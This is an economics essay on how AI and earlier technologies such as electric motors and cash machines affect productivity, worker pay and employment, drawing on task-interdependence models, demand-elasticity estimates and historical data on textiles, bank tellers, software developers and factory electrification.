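Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, build on the O-ring model that Autor used, which the economist Michael Kremer introduced in 1993 and named after the faulty seal behind the Challenger disaster. In their version, the qualities of the tasks in a job multiply. A worker has a fixed amount of time h, and the quality of each task is proportional to the time she gives it, at a rate a. A machine does a task at a fixed quality θ. Imas and a co-author write out the result when machines do k of the job's n tasks:

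output = θ^k × (a·h/(n − k))^(n − k).

In a job with three tasks, and with units chosen so that a·h = 3, a worker without machines gives each task a third of her time and does it at quality 1, so her output is 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. If a machine does one task at quality θ, she can give half her time to each of the other two. Their quality rises to 1.5, and output is θ × 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25θ. If machines do two tasks, she gives all her time to the third, and output is 3θ². If machines do all three, output is θ³.

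| Machine's quality (worker's original quality = 1) | No tasks automated | One | Two | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.13 | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 1.80 | 1.92 | 0.51 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 2.25 | 3.00 | 1.00 |

A machine that takes over one of a worker's three tasks raises output if it does that task more than 44% as well as she did. If the machine matches her original quality and takes over two tasks, output triples, because she can give the third her full attention and do it three times as well. If the machine does the third task too, output returns to its original level.

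This is how labor income can rise under partial automation. Suppose a worker alone makes one unit of output a day, which sells for $100, and machines cost nothing. Before machines, the company would pay her at most $100 a day. With machines as good as she originally was, it earns $300 a day with her and $100 without her, so it would pay her up to $200. This maximum peaks at $400 when the machines are twice as good as she originally was, and falls to zero when they are three times as good. How close her pay gets to the maximum depends on her bargaining power.

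The assumption that twice the time gives twice the quality is strong. It may be roughly right for research or design, but a support agent who already applies the refund rules correctly can't do much better by spending longer on each case. If extra time adds little to quality, the worker can only use it to handle more cases, as in the ten-task job.

Gans and Goldfarb also show that firms may have to automate several tasks together, even if machines improve smoothly. Suppose each automated task costs 2.5 units of output in machine rental. Automating one task isn't profitable until θ reaches 1.56, but automating two is profitable once θ reaches 1.41, because automating each task makes automating the other more valuable. So the firm automates nothing, and there is no early gain to measure, until θ reaches 1.41. Output per worker then jumps from 1 to 6, but profit doesn't change at that point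 because the rental equals the extra output.

Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure indices overstate displacement when tasks are complements. This holds as long as workers still have some tasks left, but the incentive to automate grows as fewer remain, for the same reason that it is stronger for truck drivers than for consultants. A reader commenting on the essay by Imas and a co-author infers that firms may wait until tools developed elsewhere can do nearly everything, and then replace the workers almost overnight.

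Software development offers some evidence that the tasks people still do limit the gains from AI. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found that large gains in writing code led to smaller gains in released software. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, where zero would mean that neither can replace the other. If both inputs started with equal weight, doubling AI effort alone would raise output by 21%, and unlimited AI effort would raise it by only 26%. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately but total usage did not. The estimate comes from a period when people still did much of the work between coding and release, and it would probably change if AI took over testing and review.

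### What people learn by doing the work

In his working paper *Workflows and Automation*, Philip Trammell begins by asking why employers hire people for jobs instead of paying them by the task. His answer is that doing one task makes a person better at related tasks. The Marginal Revolution blog post *The import of cross-task productivity*, which reprints his summary, gives the example of a programmer who spends half her time coding and half debugging.

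Suppose a feature takes a programmer four hours to code and four to debug, and AI can now write the code instantly. If she debugs the AI's code as fast as her own, a feature takes four hours and her output doubles. But she didn't write the code and may not know why it looks the way it does. If that cuts her debugging speed by 20%, a feature takes five hours and her output rises by 60%. At half her normal speed, debugging takes eight hours and the AI saves no time. If she is any slower than that, it is faster to write the code herself.

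If AI then learns to debug as well, all eight hours disappear and the programmer is replaced, even though automating the first half of her job saved little or no time. A 15% gain could also come just before AI learns to debug, if she debugs the AI's code at 57% of her normal speed.

In Trammell's model, people keep doing some tasks that machines could do because the practice helps them with tasks that machines can't do. A programmer may therefore still write much of her own code even if AI could write it well. This makes usage data harder to interpret, since people may delegate little until AI can take over the whole group of related tasks.

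Machines can also benefit from doing related tasks. Trammell expects automating two jobs to add more than twice as much as automating one if machines learn from their own and each other's experience. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), data from one task improves machines at others. One of its proofs gives conditions under which machine productivity grows without limit in every task as data accumulates, even in tasks that produced little data. In Trammell's example, a worker's best protection is what she learns from doing neighboring tasks, but machines can eventually learn it the same way.

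In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether people learn less when AI helps with the work. They recruited 52 developers, most of them freelance or professional, who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. The developers had up to 35 minutes for two short tasks, such as writing a timer that runs alongside other functions. Half of them, chosen at random, could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write complete solutions to both tasks. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz on Trio without AI.

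The AI group finished in about 23 minutes on average and the other group in about 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). Everyone with AI completed both tasks, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time on the second. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz (p = 0.01), or about 15 percentage points. Anthropic reports averages of 50% with AI and 67% without, a slightly larger gap. The difference was largest on debugging questions. People without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them on their own, which probably taught them how to debug.

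Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group by how they had used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average minutes | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handed over all the coding | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Relied on it to fix and check code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
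| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |

These groups are tiny, and the developers chose their own approach, so the more curious or able ones may be in the bottom three rows. Still, those who handed over everything were the fastest and learned little, which is consistent with Trammell's account.

Trammell welcomed the experiment as showing essentially the effect he had described. It supports his premise that writing code gives people knowledge they need for debugging. But the experiment didn't compare how long people took to debug the AI's code and their own, so it doesn't show whether the slowdown is close to the factor of two that would cancel the gain. The time saving also depended on the experiment's design. In a pilot with 20 people, the AI group was significantly faster, partly because the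 others struggled with Python syntax that had nothing to do with Trio. For the main study, Shen and Tamkin gave everyone syntax hints, and most of the AI group's lead disappeared.

### One check for several steps

A programmer who has to debug everything gains little from AI that only writes code. She gains much more if the AI can write the code, test it and fix it before she looks at it. Demirer and colleagues, in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model this possibility. They divide work into steps that follow one another in a fixed order. A person can do a step by hand, or have AI do it and check the result. AI can also do several steps in a row with one check at the end, as for the data scientist's report. They call this an AI chain. If a check takes time t and the AI gets the steps right with probabilities q₁, q₂ and so on, a chain of n steps takes an expected

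t / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

of a person's time. The AI has to get every step right, and the person has it try again until it does.

Suppose a product needs three steps that each take an hour by hand, and any check takes half an hour.

| AI's success rate per step | Hours with a check after every step | Hours with one check at the end | Cheapest arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 3.75 | 7.81 | All by hand, 3 hours |
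| 50% | 3.00 | 4.00 | AI saves nothing, 3 hours |
| 60% | 2.50 | 2.31 | Chain of two steps, third checked separately, 2.22 hours |
| 70% | 2.14 | 1.46 | Chain of three steps, 1.46 hours |
| 90% | 1.67 | 0.69 | Chain of three steps, 0.69 hours |

The best arrangement changes at success rates of 50% and about 62%, which Demirer and colleagues call reorganization thresholds. The time saved by another percentage point of reliability rises from about 3 minutes per product just below 62% to about 6 minutes just above it, because greater reliability then helps at every step of a longer chain. Output per hour is 15% higher than by hand at a success rate of 54%, and more than four times as high at 90%.

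A firm can also gain from reorganizing when the AI doesn't improve at all. Demirer and colleagues give an example with three steps, whose times can be read as minutes:

| Step | Time by hand | Time per check | AI's success rate | Expected time with AI and a check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| Second | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| Third | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

If each step is considered separately, using AI saves time only on the third, and the total time falls from 39 minutes to 35.4, or by 9%. But if AI does all three steps and a person checks only the final result, the total is 4/(0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9) ≈ 15.6 minutes, a saving of 60%. The AI fails at the second step 70% of the time, and a person does that step faster. The firm should still automate it, because if a person did the second step, someone would also have to do or check the long first step separately. An experiment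 that gave workers AI for one step at a time would measure only the 9% saving.

The order of the steps also matters. In another of their examples, a job has two steps that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. If the two kinds alternate, AI isn't worth using and the job takes 28 minutes. If the two easier steps are next to each other, AI can do both with one check, and the job takes about 24 minutes. An exposure index would give both jobs the same score.

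The model depends on two generous assumptions. One is that every new attempt has the same chance of success, but an AI system that fails at a case once may keep failing at it. The other is that checking the end of a long chain takes no more time than checking a single step. Trammell's example of a programmer suggests that it takes longer, because she finds the result harder to check if she took no part in producing it. Demirer and colleagues note that chains would still save time if each extra step added some checking time, as long as the added time was less than the step would take on its own.

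They tested three predictions by combining ratings of which tasks AI could speed up with Anthropic's data on which tasks people use Claude for. The standard US database of occupations doesn't record the order of tasks, so they had a language model put each occupation's tasks in order. They repeated the tests on 525 groups of business processes, whose 13,482 steps practitioners had listed in order.

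- Tasks that people give to AI should come next to each other in the workflow. In both datasets they did so far more often than chance would produce.
- A task should be more likely to go to AI if its neighbors do. When similar tasks appeared in different workflows, AI did them more often where it also did the neighboring ones.
- Workflows whose exposed tasks are scattered should use less AI than workflows with the same share of exposed tasks side by side, and they did.

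The results fit the model but don't show that anyone used a chain. Anthropic's data record whether people use Claude for a task, and the tests don't distinguish assisted from delegated use, so people may have checked each neighboring task separately. Neighboring tasks are also often similar, which alone could explain the first result. The second result is stronger evidence because it compares similar tasks in different surroundings. Using the list of business processes avoids relying on a language model to order the tasks, but only 4% of the list's steps matched tasks that people give to AI.

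### What happens to the worker

In all three models a small early gain can come before a large effect, and the same 15% can have quite different causes.

| | Qualities multiply (Gans and Goldfarb) | Tasks teach each other (Trammell) | AI chains (Demirer and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A possible cause of a 15% gain | Machine does one of three tasks about half as well as the worker did | Programmer debugs AI's code at 57% of her normal speed | AI gets each of three steps right 54% of the time |
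| What better AI could bring | Output triples once the machine matches her original quality and does two tasks | AI also debugs, and no work remains for her | Output per hour more than quadruples at a 90% success rate |
| Her work just before full automation | One task, with all her time | Debugging, and often coding too | One check at the end |
| Her pay at that point | Can be much higher | Has little reason to change | Can fall if the check takes less skill |

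The entries on pay matter most for the dispute about replacement. On Gans and Goldfarb's assumptions, the last human task is worth more than ever. But in a chain, the last human task is the check, and the firm pays only for the skill the check requires. If the check requires less skill than the work used to, pay falls, as it did for the inventory clerks Autor and Thompson studied.

Demirer and colleagues' model doesn't predict whether jobs will become broader or narrower. They assume that a worker's wage is proportional to the total skill her job requires, and that passing work to someone else takes time. Suppose one task needs 3 units of skill for an hour and the next needs 1 unit for two hours. One worker who does both is paid for both skills for all three hours, so she costs (3 + 1) × 3 = 12. Two specialists cost 3 + 2 = 5, plus 3 for every hour the first spends explaining the work to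 the second. If explaining takes two and a half hours, the specialists cost 12.5 in total, so the firm hires one person.

If AI does the first task, all that remains of it is a one-hour check that needs 1 unit of skill. One worker then costs 6 and two cost 5.5, so the firm splits the job between two workers. But if the check takes only 15 minutes, one worker costs 4.5 and two cost 4.75, so the firm combines the tasks again. Whether AI breaks up a job therefore depends on how long checks and handovers take, which productivity experiments rarely record.

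Interdependence also affects which workers gain. In *Automation Experiments and Inequality*, Benzell and Myers (2026) model jobs with two tasks, where workers use a machine for a task only if it is better at it than they are. Suppose a support agent's job is to find answers and write replies. A new agent has skill 2 at both tasks and an experienced agent has skill 4 at both. Output is the harmonic mean of the two skills, so the weaker skill counts for more. Without a machine, the experienced agent produces twice as much. A writing assistant with skill 4 helps only the new agent and cuts the experienced agent's lead from 100% to 50%. An assistant with skill 40 helps both, but the lead grows back to 91%, because finding answers now limits both agents and the experienced one is still twice as good at it. In many of the cases Benzell and Myers study, inequality likewise falls and then rises as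 the technology improves. A tool that mainly helps beginners at first may therefore help experts more in a later version.

A randomized experiment could show whether tasks depend on one another. One group of programmers would get AI for coding only, another for debugging only, and a third for both. If the third group saved much more time than the other two combined, adding up the gains from each task would understate the total. To tell the models apart, the experimenters would also have to record how long each task took, how good the result was and how often someone checked it. In Gans and Goldfarb's model, people do the remaining tasks better than before. In Trammell's, the remaining tasks take longer for people who didn't do the earlier work themselves. In the model where tasks form a chain, the checks between steps disappear.

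Most employment data do not show how firms divide tasks among jobs. In *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (2026), Gans shows that a study relating exposure to later outcomes can err in either direction if it ignores how firms redivide the work, and he argues that researchers have to measure the new division directly. Payroll records are not enough for that. In *But I Like Doing This! Enjoyable Tasks, Contracting, and Automation* (2026), Gans points out that workers may put extra time into tasks they enjoy, so two jobs with the same technology and the same wage bill can differ in how many hours people work and how they spend them.

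## Whether demand grows as fast as output per worker

The number of people a firm needs depends on how much it can sell, as well as on how it divides the work. At the support desk, a 15% gain in output per worker keeps all 100 agents employed if cheaper service brings in 15% more cases. Whether demand grows that much depends on its elasticity, the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by 1%.

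Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, derives the condition in a few lines. Let A be output per worker, L the number of workers and w the wage, so that output is A × L. If competition keeps the price equal to the cost of labor, each unit sells for p = w/A, and a rise in A cuts the price in proportion. Buyers want D(p) units at that price, so the industry needs

L = D(p)/A

workers. Now suppose that the elasticity e is the same at every price, which makes demand proportional to p^(−e). With a fixed wage, demand is then proportional to A^e, and employment is proportional to

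A^(e − 1).

Employment therefore rises with output per worker if e is above 1 and falls if e is below 1. The table applies the formula to the support desk's 100 agents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the usual gain from AI at 15–30% in real workplaces and 20–60% in controlled studies.

| Demand elasticity | Agents after a 15% gain | After a 30% gain | After a 60% gain |
|---|---|---|---|
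| 0 | 87 | 77 | 63 |
| 0.5 | 93 | 88 | 79 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1.5 | 107 | 114 | 126 |
| 2 | 115 | 130 | 160 |

A larger gain makes the effect larger in either direction, but only the elasticity determines whether the desk grows or shrinks.

The formula assumes buyers get the whole saving. If wages make up only 60% of the price and other costs stay the same, a 15% gain lowers the price by about 8% instead of 13%, and employment rises only if the elasticity is above about 1.7. The result is the same if wages are the whole cost but the firm keeps 40% of the saving as profit. Many companies don't charge for support, so they have no price to cut, and the number of cases depends on whether they use the saving to make their agents easier to reach.

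The formula also assumes that technology makes people faster without fully automating any of their tasks, but it still works when machines take over some tasks, as long as every unit of output needs a person for the rest, as in the first nine steps of the ten-task job. It fails once software can produce a unit alone, because extra demand then may not create more work for people. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labor market in which AI can fill whole jobs. With an elasticity of 1.5, unemployment rose by 7.2 percentage points, although the formula predicts more jobs. It rose by only 0.7 points with an elasticity of 4 and 0.3 points with an elasticity of 8, because firms then grew enough to put AI into new positions instead of existing ones.

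### Cotton, steel and cars

Elasticity can also change as prices fall. Bessen's *Automation and Jobs* (2017) studied this with up to two centuries of US data on three industries. Over the nineteenth century, output per hour in cotton textiles rose nearly 30-fold, but consumption of cotton cloth rose 100-fold, so mills needed many more workers. Employment in steel and car making also grew for decades while productivity rose quickly. Employment in all three industries later fell, although productivity kept rising. Between 1950 and 2011, the number of production workers fell from 350,000 to 16,000 in cotton and synthetic textile mills and from 550,000 to 100,000 in steelmaking.

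Bessen's explanation starts from the different uses people have for a product. A first set of clothes is worth buying even if cloth is expensive, while curtains are worth buying only if it is cheap. People buy cloth for every use that is worth more to them than the price. When cloth is expensive, most possible uses are not yet worth the price, so a price cut adds many of them. Once it is cheap, people already have nearly all the cloth they want, so a further cut adds few.

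Suppose the possible uses of cloth are worth $1 a yard on average, and their values follow an exponential distribution, one of several distributions for which Bessen proves that employment rises and then falls. The industry starts with 100 workers and a price of $4 a yard. Output per worker doubles from each row of the table to the next, while wages and population stay the same.

| Output per worker | Price per yard | Share of possible uses people buy cloth for | Elasticity at that price | Workers |
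|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4.00 | 2% | 4 | 100 |
| 2 | $2.00 | 14% | 2 | 369 |
| 4 | $1.00 | 37% | 1 | 502 |
| 8 | $0.50 | 61% | 0.5 | 414 |
| 16 | $0.25 | 78% | 0.25 | 266 |
| 32 | $0.13 | 88% | 0.13 | 151 |

Output per worker doubles at every step, but the first two doublings create jobs and the next three eliminate them. Each doubling raises the quantity sold by less than the one before, so an observer could anticipate the job losses from sales figures but not from productivity figures.

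Bessen fitted a similar curve, based on a lognormal distribution, to the actual data. The last two rows of the next table apply the employment formula to his estimates.

| | Cotton textiles | Steel | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of rapid growth | Power loom, 1814 | Bessemer process, 1856 | Ford's assembly line, 1913 |
| Growth in output per hour | 2.9% a year, 1820–1995 | 2.4% a year, 1860–1982 | 1.4% a year, 1910–2007 |
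| Early elasticity | 2.13 (1810) | 3.49 (1860) | 6.77 (1910) |
| Late elasticity | 0.02 (1995) | 0.16 (1982) | 0.15 (2007) |
| Effect of a 1% gain on jobs, early | +1.1% | +2.5% | +5.9% |
| Effect of a 1% gain on jobs, late | −1.0% | −0.8% | −0.8% |

By these estimates, a 15% gain would have raised employment in cotton textiles by about 17% in 1810 and lowered it by about 13% in 1995.

Bessen calls the elasticities very rough. The fitted curves follow demand closely, but he fitted them to the decline as well as the rise, so the close fit doesn't show that anyone could have predicted the peak. Population growth also created jobs, so employment could keep rising for a while after the elasticity fell below 1. Imports explain part of the decline. Bessen attributes 71% of the textile jobs lost between 1950 and 2011 to technology combined with weak growth in demand, but only 35% of those lost after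 1995, when foreign clothing was driving American clothing makers out of business.

The assumption about prices holds up better. In cotton and steel, output per hour moved closely with the ratio of wages to prices, as expected if buyers get the savings. The main exception was steel after 1974, when energy and materials became more expensive.

Bessen points out that faster progress creates jobs faster if demand is elastic. But demand also saturates sooner. At cotton's rate of progress, each doubling in the example would take about 24 years, so employment would grow for almost half a century. If output per worker rose by 15% every year, employment would grow for ten years. Bessen limits his forecasts about AI to the next ten or twenty years because after that markets may saturate or AI may replace whole occupations.

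### Bank tellers

Bank tellers are the standard example of workers helped by automation. Cash machines took over their most common task at a cost of 27 cents per transaction instead of $1.07. Between 1985 and 2002, the number of cash machines in the United States rose from 60,000 to 352,000, while the number of tellers rose from 500,000 to 527,000, according to econlife (2015).

Bessen (2015), in *Toil and Technology*, explains this by the growth in bank branches. Between 1988 and 2004, the average urban branch went from 20 tellers to 13, which made branches cheaper to run, and banks increased the number of urban branches by 43%. Tellers also spent less time handling cash and more time selling loans and credit cards.

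But these figures imply that urban branches had about 7% fewer tellers in total in 2004 than in 1988 (0.65 × 1.43 ≈ 0.93), so new branches made up for most of the lost jobs but not all of them. The national total could still have risen, because it covers different years and includes tellers elsewhere.

Deregulation also contributed to the new branches. Timothy Taylor, who writes the blog Conversable Economist, notes that many states relaxed their limits on branches in the 1980s and 1990s, and Autor mentions deregulation too. Neither estimates how much it mattered. If looser rules alone would have produced 20% more urban branches, cash machines would account for a further 19%, and on their own would have cut urban teller jobs by about 23%. Deregulation therefore weakens the case that the machines complemented tellers, even for the years when teller employment was growing.

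Official figures show a long decline since then. The table gives the number of tellers and the government's projection at the time.

| Year | Tellers | Projection for ten years later |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 608,000 | 689,000 |
| 2010 | 560,000 | 567,300 |
| 2016 | 502,700 | 460,900 |
| 2025 | 339,200 | 294,500 |

The 2025 figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers*, a page in its handbook of occupations, and the 2016 figures from Rieley (2018), *In the money*. The edition of *Tellers* with data for 2006 projected 13% growth by 2016 because banks were opening branches in supermarkets and shopping malls. Employment fell by 17% instead. The same edition warned that electronic banking would reduce the need for tellers "in the long run", so the Bureau had identified the technology but not when it would matter. The 2012 edition mentioned mobile banking and still projected slight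 growth. The 2016 projection was also far too optimistic. It was for a loss of 8% in ten years, but a third of the jobs had gone after nine.

In *Why ATMs didn't kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did*, the blogger David Oks (2026) accepts Bessen's account of the cash machine but argues that it leaves out the smartphone's effect on teller jobs. Cash machines did part of the teller's work, but banking still depended on branches. Mobile banking let customers manage without branches, so the teller's remaining tasks lost their value too. The number of commercial bank branches per person peaked in 2009 and has since fallen by nearly 30%. Schickling (2026), in *Vanguard Chief Economist*, reports that 36% of customers banked mainly at branches in 2007, compared with 9% in 2025.

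The timing fits Oks's account only roughly. Official figures show 8% fewer tellers in 2010 than in 2006, before mobile banking had spread far, though figures from different editions may not be fully comparable. Many customers also kept using branches after online banking became common. In 2016, over 70% of US households banked online, but about 84% of those with an account had visited a branch within the past year (Federal Reserve, 2018). Law also played a part. Brookings notes that Check 21, a 2003 act of Congress, helped make it possible to deposit a check by phone.

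Oks concludes that technology displaces workers when it creates a new way of doing things, but rarely when it automates tasks within the old one. Telephone operators are a counterexample, because dial switching eliminated most of their jobs even though customers kept making the same kind of calls.

If a different technology caused the decline in teller jobs, the narrow prediction that cash machines would not eliminate tellers was still correct. But people usually cite the cash machine to support a broader prediction, that tellers' jobs would survive automation, and that was wrong. The broader prediction was the one that mattered to someone deciding in 2005 whether to become a teller.

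Bessen's model explains why the first phase couldn't show whether demand would keep up with output per worker. The model assumes that a product has no close substitute that is quickly getting cheaper. In cotton, prices fell until people had enough cloth. In banking, a substitute for the branch appeared, and demand for branches fell regardless of what a teller visit cost. Measured elasticity describes how buyers respond to a lower price when the alternatives stay the same, so even a perfect estimate from the 1990s would not have predicted this fall in demand.

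The distinction also affects how often automation seems to eliminate jobs. Of the 271 occupations in the 1950 census, Bessen finds only one, elevator operator, that disappeared largely because of automation. He doesn't count telegraph operators, because demand for telegrams collapsed when better technology arrived. Leaving them out is reasonable for studying automation within an industry, but it understates how often new technology puts people out of work. The equivalent at the support desk would be a product that repairs its own faults, so that customers no longer need to call, and a trial of the drafting assistant would not measure that risk.

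### Demand for software

AI has made programmers more productive, so their future employment depends heavily on how much more software people will buy when it gets cheaper. In *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs*, Bessen (2026) argues that demand has been elastic for decades. Real software output in the United States has grown by about 9.3% a year. Output per developer grew by 3.9% a year from 2003 to 2022 and by 6.0% a year from 2022 to 2025. Total output grew faster than output per developer, so the number of developers rose. Bessen finds it hard to see why a further productivity gain of 50% should reduce employment when a gain of 150% since 2003 did not.

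These growth rates alone don't give the elasticity, because people also buy more software when they get richer or when new devices need it. Suppose output grew by 9.3% a year throughout and the price of software fell in line with productivity. If lower prices caused all of the growth, the elasticity was about 2.3 before 2022 and 1.5 afterward. If they caused only half of it, the elasticity was about 1.2 before 2022 and 0.8 afterward. In that case, productivity gains from AI would now be reducing the number of developers needed, even while other sources of demand kept total employment growing.

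Bessen also accepts that demand for software could become saturated, as it did for cloth. The flat app usage that Demirer and colleagues found is an early sign that people don't use more software just because programmers write more of it. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on AI coding agents, recommends measuring continued use and maintenance instead of counting new projects. It also considers customers who build their own applications with AI. In that case, the amount of software in use could rise while software companies sell less.

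But app marketplaces are only a small part of the market. *AI and Coder Employment* (Crane and Soto, 2026) finds that about 40% of US coders work in computer systems design and related services, an industry that mostly does contract work for other businesses. A business may have many programs it would order at half the price, and consumers' limited time for apps does little to limit that demand.

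*AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) compares large companies that adopted GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, at different times because their software contracts came up for review on different dates. Adoption cut quarterly hiring of technical workers by 29% after a year, without a detectable change in the total number employed. This net effect already includes the effect of any growth in the software the companies produced, so any extra demand in the first year was too small to keep hiring at its old level.

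The result doesn't give the elasticity for the whole market. A company that cuts its prices can win customers from competitors, which makes its own sales more responsive to price than total demand is. If adopters grew this way, the effect across all companies would be worse than the study's estimate. But people these companies didn't hire may have found work at smaller ones.

A better estimate would need price cuts that weren't caused by changes in demand. For example, researchers could compare software contractors that got AI tools at different times. They would record how much each contractor lowered its quotes and how much more work its clients ordered over the next several years. Crane and Soto say nobody knows in advance whether demand for coding is elastic, but they think an elastic response is more likely in the long run, because businesses need time to adapt and develop new products.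 If they are right, programmers could lose jobs first and gain them later, the reverse of what happened in the cotton industry.

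## What electricity and computers did before and after work was reorganized

Researchers usually measure early gains before businesses have adapted to a new tool. Businesses reorganized around electricity and computers long ago, so we can check whether the effects of these technologies before the reorganization predicted their effects afterward.

When economists were wondering why computers had done so little for productivity, the economic historian Paul David pointed out in *Computer and Dynamo* (1989) and *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that electricity had also taken decades to raise it. According to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, an essay on David's work, only 3% of homes used electric lighting in 1900, about twenty years after the invention of the light bulb, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machines.

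### From one steam engine to a motor on every machine

*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes a typical nineteenth-century factory, where one steam engine or water wheel drove every machine. The engine or wheel turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling, and leather belts carried the power from the shafts to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, even if materials then had to travel back and forth across the factory. The shafts turned all day, however few machines the workers were using, and a breakdown could stop the whole plant.

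At first, manufacturers replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. In a Connecticut textile mill in 1895, one motor drove 1,200 looms. Other factories of the 1890s used "group drive", in which a smaller motor turned a short shaft for each group of machines, so a manager could stop one department without stopping the rest. Under "unit drive", which became the most common method only after the First World War, every machine had its own motor and the factory needed no shafts. Managers could place machines in the order the work passed through them, and cranes could carry materials through the space that belts had filled. The US Government Printing Office added 40 presses without enlarging its building.

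Group drive typically cut coal use by 20% to 25%. Since fuel made up only 0.5% to 3% of production costs, this saved at most about 0.75% of those costs. The gains from rearranging the factory were much larger. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, an engineering professor, summarized reports from manufacturers who had switched to electric drive, many of whom produced 20% to 30% more with the same floor space, machines and workers.

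A forecast based on the coal savings would therefore have missed almost all of electricity's effect. Reports from the few factories that had already reorganized were a much better guide, although they came from enthusiasts. By 1904 most observers expected unit drive to take over for nearly all large machines, so engineers who understood how it worked correctly predicted the direction of change.

The timing was harder to predict. Unit drive often needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, because each motor had to handle its machine's maximum load. Toolmakers also had to redesign machines they had built for belts. As late as 1926, a General Electric engineer recommended group drive for many uses.

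### The surge of the 1920s

The table uses Devine's figures for all US manufacturing.

| Period | Electric motors' share of factory power | Output per hour | Output | Hours worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1899–1909 | From under 5% to 25% | +14% | +58% | +39% |
| 1909–1919 | From 25% to 53% | +12% | +41% | +25% |
| 1919–1929 | From 53% to 78% | +72% | +64% | −5% |

Between 1909 and 1919, electricity's share of power more than doubled, but output per hour grew no faster than in the decade before. Output per hour then rose by 72% in ten years. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) found that productivity growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 main groups of manufacturing industries, so the surge probably had a common cause rather than a few lucky inventions behind it.

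The trends of the 1910s did not predict the size of the productivity gain in the 1920s or the direction of employment. Hours worked in factories had grown quickly for decades, but in the 1920s factories produced much more with slightly less labor. That decline in hours did not predict later employment either. By 1948, after the Depression and another world war, factory hours were a third higher than in 1929.

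David and Wright attribute the delay mainly to the cost of abandoning factories that still worked. A company with a working steam-powered plant had little reason to build a new one just to remove the shafts. That changed as electricity from power companies became cheaper after 1914 and as firms invested heavily in new plants during the 1920s.

They also give a second cause, which had little to do with electricity. Before 1914, more than a million Europeans a year were moving to the United States. The First World War interrupted this migration, and laws passed in 1921 and 1924 ended it. After 1920, hourly industrial wages were 50% to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. Employers became choosier about whom they hired and had more reason to save labor. Nobody could have predicted the war or the immigration laws from what electric motors did for a factory in 1905, so even a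 perfect estimate of the early gain would not have been enough to predict the timing.

### Faster gains near hydropower

Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues (2020), in *Powering Up Productivity*, dispute the claim that reorganization had to take decades. They argue most factories couldn't get cheap electricity. Early power lines couldn't carry it far at a reasonable cost, so factories near hydroelectric plants had a large advantage, especially in industries that used a lot of power, such as ice-making.

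Their test compares industries that needed a lot of power with industries that needed little, both in counties within 70 kilometers of a hydroelectric plant and in counties farther away. The industries that needed a lot of power had a larger productivity lead near the plants, as expected if cheap electricity raised productivity. The extra lead was 4% as early as 1900 and about 11% in 1920, comparing an industry at the 75th percentile of energy use with one at the 25th. Within about ten years, factories near the plants also used more equipment per worker and a wider range of occupations.

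When Fiszbein and colleagues compared only industries and ignored location, the gains didn't appear until 1930. The long delay in national figures is real, but it may reflect the slow spread of cheap power more than slow learning inside factories. If so, the delay for AI could be much shorter than for electricity, because using an AI model doesn't require a power line to each customer's factory.

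Their results leave open the possibility that reorganization was important. Damron (2025), in *Gains from factory electrification*, examined reorganization more directly, using state reports on 714 cotton mills in North Carolina between 1905 and 1926. When a mill electrified, its output per worker rose 10% relative to mills that didn't. The extra machinery and power explained little of this gain, so Damron attributes most of it to better layouts, although the reports did not record layouts.

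Damron also found that mills running entirely on electricity had a much larger productivity advantage than mills that combined it with steam or water. This fits the idea that most of the gain comes after a full conversion. But the fully electric mills may also have been newer or better managed. Unlike the first comparison, this one doesn't follow the same mill before and after a change.

### Which factory jobs shrank and which grew

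The first electric motors threatened mainly the people who looked after steam engines. The larger losses came later, among the many laborers who had carried materials between machines before electrification. Damron cites an estimate that this work accounted for more than 20% of the average factory's wage bill. Better layouts shortened the distances, and electric cranes and conveyors did much of the remaining carrying.

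Goldin and Katz, in *The Origins of Technology-Skill Complementarity* (1998), report that laborers fell from 23.6% of manufacturing workers in 1910 to 14.3% in 1940. They also compared 57 industries and found that those that bought more electricity employed better-educated factory workers. In 1940, high school graduates made up about 28% of young male blue-collar workers in the average industry, and their share was 3.6 points higher in industries where purchased electricity supplied 18 percentage points more of the power. Industries that bought more electricity also paid more, though Goldin and Katz caution that the reason may be that these industries had newer factories.

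Pay inside the North Carolina mills changed in a similar way. After a mill electrified, the wages of its best-paid men rose by about 4.5% and those of its best-paid women by about 3.5%, while the lowest wages didn't change. Since the mills reported only their highest and lowest wages, we don't know how the wages in between changed.

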